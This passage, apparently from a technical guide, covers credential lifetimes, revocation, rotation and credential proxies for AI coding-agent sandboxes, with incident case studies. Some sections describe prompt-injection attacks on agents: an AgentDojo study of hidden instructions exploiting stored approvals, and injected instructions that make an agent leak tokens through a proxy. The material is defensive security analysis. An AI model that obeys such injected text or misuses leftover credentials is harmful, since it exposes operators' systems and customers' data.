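Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Changing one event changes its hash and breaks every later link, so erasing a customer's row would look the same as an attacker deleting evidence. The researchers avoid this by keeping content out of the log. They record facts such as which tool ran and whether it succeeded, and they filter out secrets before storing anything.

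Their log of the 45 sessions contained no credential matches and took up a fifth as much space as the transcripts. The lack of matches is weak evidence that the filter works, because the log left out nearly all the text in which the filter might have failed. An investigator couldn't use such a log to find out which customers' rows the agent had printed, and a new harness couldn't resume the task from it. A company that needs to do either could store the content separately, encrypt each record with its own key, and include only the encrypted version in the hash chain. Destroying a key would then make that record unreadable without breaking the chain.

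Model providers face a similar conflict between deleting sensitive data and keeping evidence of misuse. When Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5, it argued that it could detect sophisticated misuse, including theft of customers' credentials, only by comparing many requests. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that businesses in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer, and said that eligible customers could have zero retention until it was ready. The system gives customers control over deletion, but they still have to decide how much evidence to give up.

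### Why a leaked record is harder to fix than a leaked key

Revoking the registry key disables all its copies at once, but the company has to delete the customer rows place by place. Suppose the rows have reached all seven places in the first table and each deletion has a 95% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that no copy remains is

$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70.$$

The company would have a 30% chance of missing at least one, even with a fairly reliable process.

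A breach in autumn 2026 exposed credentials and personal data. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, an attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that runs and trains AI models for others. The key opened a storage area with records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training. A few of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these credentials to reach other tools and found support emails, contact details and more credentials there. The attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours.

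Fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials in the exposed records, but those credentials were enough for the attacker to get in. A large archive can therefore be a risk even if few of its records contain secrets. A stored transcript can also still contain a working credential after a year.

Cursor replaced every exposed credential it found, as well as all those in use across its internal systems, and asked outside services to revoke customers' keys. It could only notify the people whose emails and conversations the attacker had copied. Other Fireworks customers were in a similar position. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reports that the attacker read driver's license data belonging to Uber, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, describes the exposure of conversations with Notion's assistant.

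Some sensitive data can also be replaced; a bank can replace a leaked card number, for example. In Cursor's case, the thief used replaceable credentials to copy records that can't be replaced. Companies running agents therefore have reason to cancel exposed credentials quickly and to keep customer data out of transcripts. The coding agent could have diagnosed the import failure from the row numbers and error messages, or from a few invented rows in the same format, without printing any customer's details.

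## Does a credential stop working when the sandbox is destroyed?

A credential usually keeps working after the sandbox is destroyed, because its validity depends on the service that accepts it, and that service normally receives no notice that the sandbox has ended. How long a leftover copy keeps working depends mostly on the kind of credential the operator put in the sandbox.

A long-lived key has no expiry date, or one that is months away. An expiring token stops working at a set time. A leased credential comes from a secrets manager such as HashiCorp Vault, which creates it for a limited period and then revokes it. For example, Vault might create a new database account for each sandbox and delete it when the lease runs out, unless the harness renews the lease. Any of these credentials can also be bound, meaning it works only from a particular machine or with a particular cryptographic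 key. IDPro, an association for people who work on digital identity, calls such tokens client-bound, as opposed to bearer tokens.

| Kind of credential | What ends it | If the sandbox crashes and nobody acts | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Somebody revokes it | It works indefinitely | A copy |
| Expiring token | Its expiry time | It works until that time | A copy |
| Leased credential | The secrets manager withdraws it | It works until the lease runs out and the withdrawal succeeds | A copy |
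| Bound token | Its expiry time or revocation | It works until then, under the right conditions | A copy, plus the right machine or key |

When the lease on a database account ends, the secrets manager has to revoke the account. If it can't reach the database at that moment, the account keeps working until a later attempt succeeds. A signed token doesn't need this step, because the server only has to compare the token's expiry time with its own clock.

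### How to calculate the time left

Let $t_{\text{end}}$ be the time of teardown, $t_{\text{exp}}$ the time the credential expires and $t_{\text{rev}}$ the time somebody revokes it. Revocation can take a while to reach every server that checks the credential, so let $d$ be that propagation delay. The time for which a copy remains usable after teardown is then

$$U = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(t_{\text{exp}},\ t_{\text{rev}} + d) - t_{\text{end}}\bigr).$$

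A credential with no expiry date has an infinite $t_{\text{exp}}$, and $t_{\text{rev}}$ is infinite if nobody revokes it. The coding agent's registry key has no expiry date and nobody revokes it, so $U$ has no limit.

In April 2026, Pluto Security decoded a token from the environment variables of a Claude Managed Agents sandbox. All web traffic from the sandbox has to pass through a proxy, and programs in the sandbox use this token to identify themselves to it. The issue and expiry times in the token were 14,400 seconds apart, or four hours. For a session that starts when Anthropic issues the token and ends 20 minutes later, with no revocation,

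$$U = 4\text{ h} - 20\text{ min} = 3\text{ h } 40\text{ min}.$$

The token would therefore outlive the session by 11 times the length of the session.

A one-hour token would have had 40 minutes left. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, recommends one hour as a general upper limit. It also says that the right lifetime varies and that protections such as binding can justify adjusting it. NIST (2026) announced the final version on September 15. It covers token lifetimes, revocation and the reuse of stolen tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026).

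Many services issue a short-lived access token along with a refresh token, which often lasts much longer and can be exchanged for new access tokens. If both are in the sandbox, a thief who copies the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens after the first one expires, so $t_{\text{exp}}$ in the calculation should be the refresh token's expiry time.

### Tokens that work only from one place

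Pluto Security also tried to use the decoded token from a different container. The token had not expired, but the proxy refused it with a "403" error because the token was bound to its original container. This was a little surprising, since a field in the token indicated that container binding was off. Pluto thinks that the proxy probably matches each connection's network address with the container's identifier, and that the field controls a stricter check that Anthropic had not yet turned on.

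Pluto did not test reuse after teardown. The proxy might delete its record of a container as soon as Anthropic destroys it, in which case a thief could not use the token for its remaining 3 hours 40 minutes. But if the proxy only compares network addresses, a new container assigned the old address might be able to use the old token. Anthropic may well prevent this, and anyone could check with two sessions, though it might take a while.

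Neither binding nor expiry hides the token's contents. Any process in the sandbox could read the customer's organization identifier, the session identifier and the full list of hosts that the sandbox was allowed to contact. That list would help an attacker smuggle data out, and a copy of the token in a log would still contain it long after the token expired.

Binding to a key works differently:

1. The sandbox generates a private key and a matching public key.
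2. The issuer ties the token to the public key.
3. With each request, the sandbox sends the token and a fresh signature made with the private key.
4. The server rejects the request if the signature doesn't match.

Destroying the sandbox can end a credential only when using the token requires a signature from a private key. If the only copy of that key was in the sandbox's memory, nobody can produce a valid signature after teardown, even if the token hasn't expired and appears in logs. But malicious code running in the sandbox could copy the key along with the token, unless special hardware holds the key. A full snapshot also copies a key held in memory.

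Binding also makes some legitimate work harder. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes* notes that it may limit delegation, where one program passes its access to another. An agent that starts helper agents in their own sandboxes would need a separate token for each. An agent's tools, such as Git and package managers, would also have to support signed requests, but many are built for simple bearer tokens.

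### Why revocation can take minutes

Large services check credentials on many servers around the world. When a customer deletes a key, each server keeps accepting it until the deletion reaches that server.

Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured how long Google continues to accept deleted keys, in tests for the security firm Aikido. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it and then sent three to five requests per second until every request had failed for several minutes. The last successful request came between about 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of around 16. Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Someone with a stolen key could keep sending requests until one reached a server that had not yet registered the deletion.

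If a harness created such a key for each 20-minute task and deleted it at teardown, a copy could have kept working for more than 20 minutes after the task ended. Leon recommends treating deletion as a 30-minute operation. Google's newer keys for its Gemini models stopped working after about a minute, and its service account keys after about five seconds, so Google's scale did not make the longer delay unavoidable. Google nevertheless told customers in the dialog for deleting a key that "once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests". Google first closed Leon's report as something it would not fix, then reopened it on May 22, 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may be shorter now.

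Leon cites Eduard Agavriloae's earlier finding that deleted AWS access keys kept working for about four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. The formula above would give $U = 4$ seconds for the deleted key, but a new credential has its own expiry date, and the operator may not know it exists. A credential that can create others is therefore a poor choice for a sandbox, even if the operator can revoke it quickly.

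### Temporary AWS credentials

AWS's temporary credentials stay valid until they expire and "cannot be revoked", according to *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, meaning that nobody can cancel the credential itself. But AWS checks a credential's permissions at every request, so a customer can remove them and leave the holder with a valid credential that can't do anything. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* calls this revoking too. The change may take a few minutes to take effect.

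Temporary credentials usually belong to a role, a set of permissions that many users or programs can take on, and the standard way to revoke them early applies to the whole role. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a rule that denies every request made with credentials issued before a chosen time. If 40 sandboxes share a role and the operator applies this rule when one of them ends, the other 39 also lose access and have to obtain new credentials. AWS's command-line tool stores credentials until they expire, so a running agent may keep presenting ones that AWS now refuses.

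Blocking one sandbox's credentials without affecting other sandboxes takes planning. AWS has published a method for blocking a specific user's sessions, and a patent filing, *Invalidating AWS temporary role assumption access credentials*, proposes using tags attached to each session. An operator who gave every sandbox its own session name or tag could presumably block only that sandbox's access. Giving each sandbox its own role would also work, but the operator would have to manage many more roles.

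Operators can also delete a grant without disabling the credentials already issued under it. In the forum thread *temp credentials still valid despite deleted the s3 access grant*, a customer deleted the grant that allowed someone to obtain credentials for stored files, but credentials already issued still worked. A reply explains that the storage service checks each request's signature but not whether the grant still exists. To block the old credentials, the customer needs an explicit rule that denies them.

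If the operator does nothing, a temporary credential keeps working until its default duration ends. AWS role sessions last one hour by default, which customers can raise to 12. Another type of temporary AWS credential lasts 12 hours by default and can be set to last between 15 minutes and 36 hours. If one is issued with the default duration at the start of a 20-minute task, it still works for 11 hours and 40 minutes after the task ends.

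### When the sandbox crashes before revocation

Revoking each credential during teardown shortens $U$ when teardown goes as planned. If the revocation command is in a script inside the sandbox, a sandbox crash stops the script too. Moving the command to the harness helps, but the harness can also crash, or the issuer may not respond to its request. Scripts that run after the container is gone can also fail unnoticed.

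Small failure rates add up when credentials don't expire. Take an operator that runs 1,000 sandboxes a day and fails to revoke one credential in 200. Five credentials a day outlive their sandboxes. With long-lived keys, 1,825 of them would still work after a year. With tokens that expire within an hour of teardown, the average number still working at any moment would be at most

$$5 \times \tfrac{1}{24} \approx 0.2.$$

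A credential that expires will stop working even if nobody notices the crash. Issuers often can't revoke a signed token everywhere at once, so the NIST draft recommends pairing short-lived access tokens with refresh tokens. The issuer can then end a session by refusing the next refresh. An operator could do the same for a sandbox by keeping the refresh token in the harness and passing in a new access token every few minutes. After a crash, the sandbox would receive no new tokens, and the last one would soon expire.

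A second safeguard is a separate program that regularly compares the credentials the operator has issued with the sandboxes still running, and revokes any whose sandbox is gone. The harness has to record each credential's identifier before handing the credential over, so that a crash can't leave behind an unrecorded credential.

According to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*, the access that customers give to outside companies ends automatically after an approved period, but the customer can revoke it sooner, for instance when the work finishes early. Combining expiry with early revocation seems right for agents, whose tasks often finish long before the time limit.

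Expiry doesn't protect against an attacker who has the issuer's signing key, because the attacker can sign new tokens with any expiry date. NIST's draft describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

A credential that has not expired can be used for something its owner never intended. Ding and colleagues give the example of a stored credential that grants access long after the user meant it to lapse. The approvals that people give to coding agents can also last longer than intended.

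*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eight coding agents and found that four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode) can store a user's approval as a rule that allows later actions without asking. The rules vary in breadth. If a user of Gemini CLI permanently approves the command `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes who may read one file, the agent stores a rule for `chmod` in general. Goose stores only the name of the tool. After a single harmless task, Goose's rules covered every later action in the test that would otherwise have needed approval. Codex's rules covered 12% of such actions even after 64 tasks.

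The researchers then measured whether old approvals help an attacker. They used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions to do something harmful. Software around each of six models imitated the agents' approval rules, and blocked any action with side effects that neither the current task nor an earlier one had justified. With no earlier tasks, no attack succeeded. After 64 harmless tasks, with approvals stored per tool, the results were:

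| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% |

As the history grew, the approval rules came to let nearly all the attempts through. The models did not generally become more likely to follow the hidden instructions, and Gemini tried the harmful action less often. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never tried it, so no attack on that model succeeded at any history length. This suggests that old approvals are dangerous mainly for models that are easy to trick.

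The increase from zero would be less clear-cut in practice, because the software treated every request for approval as a refusal, whereas a busy developer might click "allow". However, the researchers picked the earlier, harmless tasks without checking whether their approvals would help the attack, so an attacker who could influence those tasks might do better.

For the four models that were clearly vulnerable, narrowing stored approvals to an exact resource, such as one email recipient, cut the success rate to between 1.2% and 3.9%. Limiting each approval to the current task cut it to zero. That result follows almost directly from the design, because the harmful actions were always outside the current task. However, this limit means users have to approve the same action again in the next task.

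In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the real Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 cases based on programming tasks. This time the approved command stayed the same and the researchers changed what it did, for example by replacing the program it called. Stored approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. The increase was largest for Goose and limited for Codex.

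These experiments concern approvals, not credentials, but the two are riskier together because an approval lets an agent act without asking and a credential that still works lets the action succeed. Whether teardown removes the approval depends on where the agent stores it. Codex saves its approval rules in its own settings directory, outside the project, so they are deleted with the sandbox if that directory is inside it. When Codex runs on a developer's laptop, the rules remain and also apply to the next project.

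### How long forgotten credentials keep working

When credentials have no expiry date, owners often leave them active for years. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) reports that the security firm GitGuardian retested secrets it had found and confirmed as valid in 2022, and 64% still worked in January 2026. If owners had disabled them at a steady rate over about three and a half years, that would be only around 12% a year. More probably, some owners acted within days and most of the rest never did. GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, and these were leaked keys of all sorts, not keys left over from sandboxes. Still, the figure is a reason to doubt that someone will eventually disable old keys.

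AI agents add to the number of leftover credentials. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a 12-week study by Arrakis Security of thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Some of these run only monthly or quarterly, so not all of them were abandoned. But 19% of the agents studied had non-expiring keys or tokens in their configuration. About a quarter of the dormant agents would also start in response to an unsigned request from outside the company, so an attacker might be able to use an agent's stored access just by starting it, without stealing the credential. Arrakis sells security for AI agents, and its customers may not be typical.

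Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposes an open standard under which every leaked key would be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". That would be much faster than Google's 23 minutes or GitGuardian's several years. But the sixty seconds start only when somebody finds the key, and a copy in an old session log or a forgotten snapshot may go unnoticed for a long time. The only limit on how long such a copy works may be the expiry date the operator chose before the task began.

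## How should credentials be rotated after use, and how does rotation fail?

Disabling a long-lived key stops a thief from using it, but also cuts off every legitimate program that depends on it. Rotation replaces the key with a new one and disables the old one, so those programs keep running and leftover copies of the old key stop working. Rotation usually fails because someone missed a credential, or because the credentials were replaced in an order that let an attacker collect the new ones.

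### The five steps

Suppose the coding agent installed a malicious package during its task, and the company has to assume that somebody copied everything in the sandbox. It would then do the following:

1. List every credential the session could reach. The list starts with the Git token and the registry key, and continues with whatever an attacker could obtain by using them. If the Git token can change the project's build scripts, and the build has a deployment key, then anyone with the token can write a script that prints that key. The deployment key belongs on the list even though it was never in the sandbox.
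2. Cut off the credentials that can read or issue other credentials. Here, that means the Git token.
3. Issue replacements.
4. Deploy them to every program that needs one.
5. Confirm that servers refuse the old ones.

The first step amounts to a small calculation. Let $S_0$ be the credentials in the sandbox. Each round adds whatever the previous set could reach:

$$S_{n+1} = S_n \cup \{c : \text{some credential in } S_n \text{ can read or issue } c\}.$$

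The company repeats this until the set stops growing.

Finding every program that uses a key can take longer than replacing it. *Why Is Credential Rotation So Hard?* (McDaniel, 2026) describes one leaked key with copies in code, a configuration file, a build pipeline, a secrets store and a Jira ticket. Rotating it takes three days by hand and a few hours with a full inventory. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells such inventories, so the exact ratio shouldn't carry much weight. A companion checklist, *Credential Rotation Blast Radius* (McDaniel, 2026), includes the question of how to roll back if something breaks. After a theft, though, restoring the old key would let the thief in again, so the fallback has to be another new key.

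The last step in rotation is to test that the old credentials no longer work. Cardiet (2026), in *The Credentials Were Rotated. They Still Worked*, reports that an organization told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont it had rotated all its exposed credentials. Beaumont checked that its disclosure policy allowed testing, tried them, and found that they still worked. The evidence is one social media post about one unnamed organization, but the test takes little effort and any company can run it on its own keys. The test should also cover whatever an attacker obtained with the old key. Wes (2026) points out in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* that defenders can revoke a token and still leave an attacker with working access somewhere else, such as an open browser session.

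### Why the order matters

In this example, credential A can read the store that holds credentials B and C, and an attacker has copies of all three. The company plans to replace all three, and the two columns differ only in when it disables A.

| Time | Replacing B first | Disabling A first |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The company puts a new B in the store and disables the old B | The company disables A |
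| 10:05 | The attacker uses A to read the new B | The attacker tries A, and the store refuses it |
| 10:10 | The company disables A, then replaces C | The company replaces B and C |
| Result | The attacker has a working B | The attacker has three dead credentials |

In the first case, the attacker would still have access, even though the company's records would show three completed rotations and all three old credentials would fail Beaumont's test.

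If two credentials can each read the store that holds the other's replacement, replacing them one at a time is unsafe in either order. The company has to disable both before it issues either replacement. Some services take minutes to apply a deletion, so it should also wait until each store rejects the old credential that could read it before putting anything new there. If either old credential could also issue credentials, the company has to search the issuer's records for any that the attacker created.

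Disabling A first makes every program that relies on it fail until it gets a replacement. Routine rotation usually avoids this by reversing the order. The operator issues the new key, deploys it, and disables the old one only after everything has switched over. But if somebody has stolen the old key, they can read the replacements while both keys still work, so the company has to choose between an outage and a possible second theft.

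### The Trivy compromise

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Its maintainers build and publish it with GitHub workflows, which are scripts that run automatically on a temporary machine. One workflow ran on changes proposed by outsiders and had access to the project's secrets. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026), an analysis for the security firm Boost Security, reports that an attacker exploited this workflow on February 27, 2026 and read secrets from the machine's memory. The secrets included a token for aqua-bot, an account that Aqua's automation used. At least 33 workflows across Aqua's projects relied on that token, under the name `ORG_REPO_TOKEN`.

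On March 1, the maintainers disclosed the incident and rotated credentials. Proulx originally wrote that they had never rotated the aqua-bot token, then published a correction. Another researcher, Adnan Khan, had noticed that a scheduled workflow depending on `ORG_REPO_TOKEN` failed six times in a row, starting at around 06:08 UTC on February 28, and succeeded again at 18:06 on March 1. Most likely, somebody replaced the token, which was the most obvious credential, on February 28, before the public disclosure, and this left the workflow without a working one for about a day and a half.

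The reported dates don't fully agree. The security firm Snyk reports that the attacker used the stolen token on March 1 to make the Trivy repository temporarily private and delete years of releases, and also took more credentials from the build environment. If Proulx's date is right, that token should already have stopped working. Snyk may have given the disclosure date for slightly earlier events, or the attacker may have had another credential by then.

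The attacker came back on March 19 and, at about 17:43 UTC, triggered Trivy's own release process to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. They also redirected version tags, the labels that other projects use to choose which version of a component to run. They pointed 76 of the 77 tags of one Trivy component, and all seven of another, to code that stole credentials and then ran the normal scan. Projects began running the attacker's code without changing anything themselves. The malicious release was available for about three hours, and some of the redirected tags for about 12 hours.

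GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), an advisory on the attack, states as fact that the March rotation "was not atomic". The maintainers didn't revoke all the credentials at once, and the process took a few days. The advisory adds that the attacker *could have* used a still-valid token to read the newly issued secrets, which *could have* made the March 19 attack possible. This is the problem with A and B, but the advisory offers it only as a possibility and gives no evidence that the attacker read a new secret.

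Aqua Security's own account suggests a simpler failure. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) states that the rotation "was not fully comprehensive" and that the attacker kept access through credentials that still worked. In March, Proulx and ramimac's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) both left open how the attacker got back in. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), published in August, draws on a later chronology from Aqua and reports that activity continued after March 1 through another user's token, which turned up again on March 19. If so, the attacker didn't need to steal any replacements, because the rotation had missed one of the original credentials. Both failures may have happened, but the public evidence for the missed credential is stronger.

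The second cleanup was incomplete too. On March 22, the attacker used Docker Hub credentials to publish two more malicious versions, and somebody made internal Aqua repositories public. GitHub's advisory describes the Docker Hub credentials as "separately-compromised" but doesn't explain how they were compromised. Proulx's list of secrets available to the malicious build on March 19 includes a Docker Hub token, so the attacker may have taken it then and used it before anyone replaced it. Proulx also found that Aqua had not replaced a 2019 key it used to sign some of its packages, although the build wrote that key to disk unencrypted.

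The maintainers eventually stopped trying to work out which credentials the attacker had. Their closing statement, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* (itaysk, 2026), reports a full reset that left no previously issued credential valid. A full reset requires a list of every issuer, but it can be done without knowing which credentials were stolen.

### What applies to agent sandboxes

The stolen token came from a build pipeline, not an AI agent's sandbox, but both are short-lived machines that run code strangers can influence, and both often hold credentials that outlast them. On March 19, the attacker added workflows to print other projects' secrets. Someone who stole a coding agent's Git token could do the same if that token could change workflows.

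A stolen coding agent's token may not do damage on the same scale, because Aqua-bot could publish software to a very large number of users, while the agent's token might cover one private repository. The case also doesn't show how often attackers steal credentials from agents.

### One missed credential

Like Trivy, Grafana Labs missed a credential during rotation in 2026. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), malicious code ran on the company's build machines on May 11 and leaked credentials. Grafana rotated the ones it believed were involved, but 60 hours later the attacker used the one it had missed, copied all the company's repositories, and demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay.

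Grafana needed a second response because it had missed one credential. It first suspended every GitHub application, including those it had no reason to suspect, within about three and a half hours of confirming the breach on May 16. By late the next day, it had confirmed that every credential the attacker might have reached was suspended or replaced. It then froze non-critical code changes for more than eight days. Engineers scanned 1,200 repositories and audited 280 applications.

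Rotation sometimes fails because people knowingly leave a credential unchanged. After attackers breached the login provider Okta in 2023, the internet company Cloudflare rotated the exposed credentials except for one token and three service accounts, which it thought were unused. According to UpGuard, an attacker used those four a month later to reach Cloudflare's internal wiki and source code system. UpGuard recommends rotating every credential within reach and requiring a last-used date from the logs to justify any exception, though that date only shows whether anyone has used the credential so far.

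### After every session, on a schedule, or on suspicion

Trivy's maintainers and Grafana rotated credentials because they knew about a theft. An operator of agent sandboxes often won't know, because copying a token leaves no trace at the issuer until somebody uses the copy. The operator therefore needs a policy for rotating credentials even when no theft is known.

Suppose all the company's agents share one registry key, and 1,000 sandboxes a day run for 20 minutes each. On average, about 14 are running at any moment. The policies compare like this:

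| Policy | How long a stolen copy works | Risk of outages | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every session | Until the session in which it was stolen ends, or less | High, because about 13 other sandboxes are using the key | 1,000 rotations a day |
| Every 90 days | 45 days on average, 90 at most | Low, if old and new keys overlap | About 4 rotations a year |
| Only on suspicion | Until somebody notices | Rare, but urgent and hard to plan for | None until an incident, then possibly weeks |

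The 45-day average assumes that theft is equally likely on any day, and all the figures assume that the thief can't obtain the replacement credential.

If one rotation in 1,000 broke something, a company that ran 1,000 sessions a day and rotated a key after each one would have about one outage a day. Rotating the key every 90 days would cause about one every 250 years. This comparison slightly understates the risk of the 90-day schedule, because a company that rotates a key 1,000 times a day has to automate the process and will soon find any program that still uses the old key, while one that does it four times a year may have forgotten how.

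Rotating credentials only when someone suspects a compromise takes little effort, but it can leave a forgotten credential valid for years. In 2022, the software company Klue issued a GitHub token to an outside firm for a limited trial, and nobody revoked it when the trial ended. ISMS.online's *Klueless how a four year old credential led to a major hack* (2026) reports that attackers used the token on June 11, 2026. Even yearly rotation would have disabled it long before then.

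If the company can't avoid sharing a key, the best compromise is probably to rotate it on a schedule, and immediately whenever someone suspects it has been compromised. Rotating after a session makes sense in unusual cases, such as when an agent has handled a powerful key while reading text from untrusted sources. With 1,000 ordinary sessions a day, it makes more sense to stop sharing the key than to rotate it after each one.

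### Credentials issued for each session

If each sandbox gets its own short-lived credential, there is usually nothing to rotate at the end. The operator can revoke the credential without disturbing other sandboxes, and if nobody does, it soon expires. GitHub offers this through GitHub Apps, registered programs that request tokens as needed. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy*, those tokens last one hour and cover only the places where the organization has installed the app. Before ending its freeze, Grafana similarly required each repository to switch to a service that issues short-lived, narrowly limited credentials.

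Boost Security's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) notes that a thief can still use a short-lived token until it expires. Rotation is therefore unnecessary only if the token could not read or issue anything that outlasts it. For example, if a one-hour token can read a store containing a permanent database password, the password needs replacing even after the token has expired.

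The harness requests session tokens with a master credential, such as a GitHub App's private key. This credential never needs to enter a sandbox, so the operator doesn't need to rotate it when a session ends. The operator does need to rotate it on a schedule, and immediately if somebody may have broken into the harness or if an employee with access to it leaves. In an emergency, the operator first disables the master credential, then revokes the tokens already issued or waits an hour for them to expire, and only then stores new secrets in places those tokens could access.

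Rotating one master key is far less work than rotating thousands of session credentials, but a thief who gets the key can issue tokens for every repository the app can reach. In Grafana's case, the attacker made the first malicious commit 60 hours after the leak, using an account called grafana-delivery-bot. A one-hour token stolen on May 11 would have expired long before then, so the attacker must have had a longer-lived credential or a way to get new tokens.

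## Can secrets be kept out of the sandbox altogether?

Even a one-hour session token is a real credential that code in the sandbox can copy. A credential proxy avoids this by running outside the sandbox and adding the real credential to permitted requests after they leave. The sandbox holds only a placeholder, which is useless anywhere else. Credentials that work with a proxy therefore need much less cleanup. Some don't work with one, and the platform may also put its own credentials in the sandbox.

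### How a credential proxy works

Suppose the company puts the coding agent's registry key behind a proxy. Installing a private library then works roughly like this:

1. The company stores the key outside the sandbox, with a list of hosts that may receive it.
2. The sandbox starts with a placeholder in the environment variable that used to hold the key.
3. The package manager puts the placeholder in a request to the registry, as if it were the key. Network rules force the request through the proxy.
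4. The proxy decrypts the request. HTTPS normally prevents this, so the sandbox has to trust certificates that the proxy issues.
5. The proxy checks the destination. If the registry is on the list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection.
6. The registry replies. Some proxies search the reply for the key and remove it before the sandbox sees it.

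The destination check matters because some websites repeat back whatever they receive. If the proxy sent the key to one of them, the reply would carry the key into the sandbox. Searching the reply for the key helps if an approved host repeats it, for instance in an error message.

If the agent now prints its configuration file, only the placeholder reaches the session log, the model provider and any snapshot. Codex's setup phase, however, uses real values, which a script can save to disk. A hijacked agent can still use the key through the proxy. In the healthcare design described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), an attacker who takes over an agent gets access to the proxy but not to the keys behind it. That access should end when the sandbox is destroyed, as long as the proxy then stops accepting the sandbox's requests.

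### Giving the key to one command, or to an outside tool

A harness can instead give the real key to one command at a time. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how Gemini CLI removes credentials from the environment before each command. Gemini CLI looks for variable names containing words such as TOKEN or SECRET, and for values that resemble GitHub tokens. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes an approach in which a tool that needs a token then gets it through an explicit approval.

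The approved command has the real key while it runs, so it can print the key or save it to a file. Package managers often run installation scripts from the packages they download, and those scripts normally inherit the same environment variables.

Other platforms keep the key with a tool that runs outside the sandbox. For example, the agent asks the tool to search a project's issues, and the tool calls the service and returns the result. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to services. OpenAI stores MCP credentials in a vault and uses them from its own servers, and Anthropic does much the same.

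In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) apply this to SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines. Their prototype broker checks the command against an approved template, checks the remote machine's identity, and then runs the command itself. They decided against letting the agent borrow the key for signatures because limits on a borrowed key would be hard to enforce.

| Approach | Where the real key is | What a leftover copy of the workspace may hold | What it works for |
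|---|---|---|---|
| Credential proxy | Outside the sandbox | The placeholder | Programs that send the key unchanged over HTTPS |
| Injection for one command | In that command's process | The real key, if the command saved it | Almost any program |
| Tool outside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox | The tool's results | Operations that somebody has built into a tool |

### Four designs

According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, customers of Claude Managed Agents can store a secret in a vault as an environment variable, and the sandbox receives a placeholder instead. The customer chooses which hosts may receive the secret. They can list up to 16 entries or choose "unrestricted", which permits any host the sandbox can reach, according to Anthropic's *Credentials*. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* reported in spring 2026 that sandboxes could reach the whole internet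 by default. If both the secret's allowed hosts and the sandbox's network access are unrestricted, an injected instruction could make the agent send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the service's proxy would replace it with the secret.

The customer also chooses whether the proxy replaces placeholders in a request's headers, its body or both (the default). Suppose the agent has a placeholder for a GitHub token, and an injected instruction tells it to post that placeholder as a public comment. With body substitution on, the proxy would insert the real token because the comment goes to an approved host, and GitHub would publish it. With substitution limited to headers, the comment would contain only the placeholder. Anthropic calls headers-only substitution the narrower configuration, and it seems the right choice for any service that accepts credentials in headers.

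OpenAI sets stricter limits on where its vault credentials can be sent. It requires exact host names, without wildcards, and supplies secrets only over HTTPS. A separate list determines which hosts the sandbox may contact at all.

The two companies also differ on rotation. If a customer replaces a key in Anthropic's vault, running sessions pick up the new value on their next call, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. At OpenAI, an existing sandbox keeps the old credential, so the customer has to start a new session to use the new one. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault doesn't revoke it, so anyone who suspects theft still has to cancel it with the service that issued it.

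Deno uses the same basic method for its sandboxes. Printing the variable for an API key shows only a placeholder, which Deno replaces with the real key only in requests to approved hosts.

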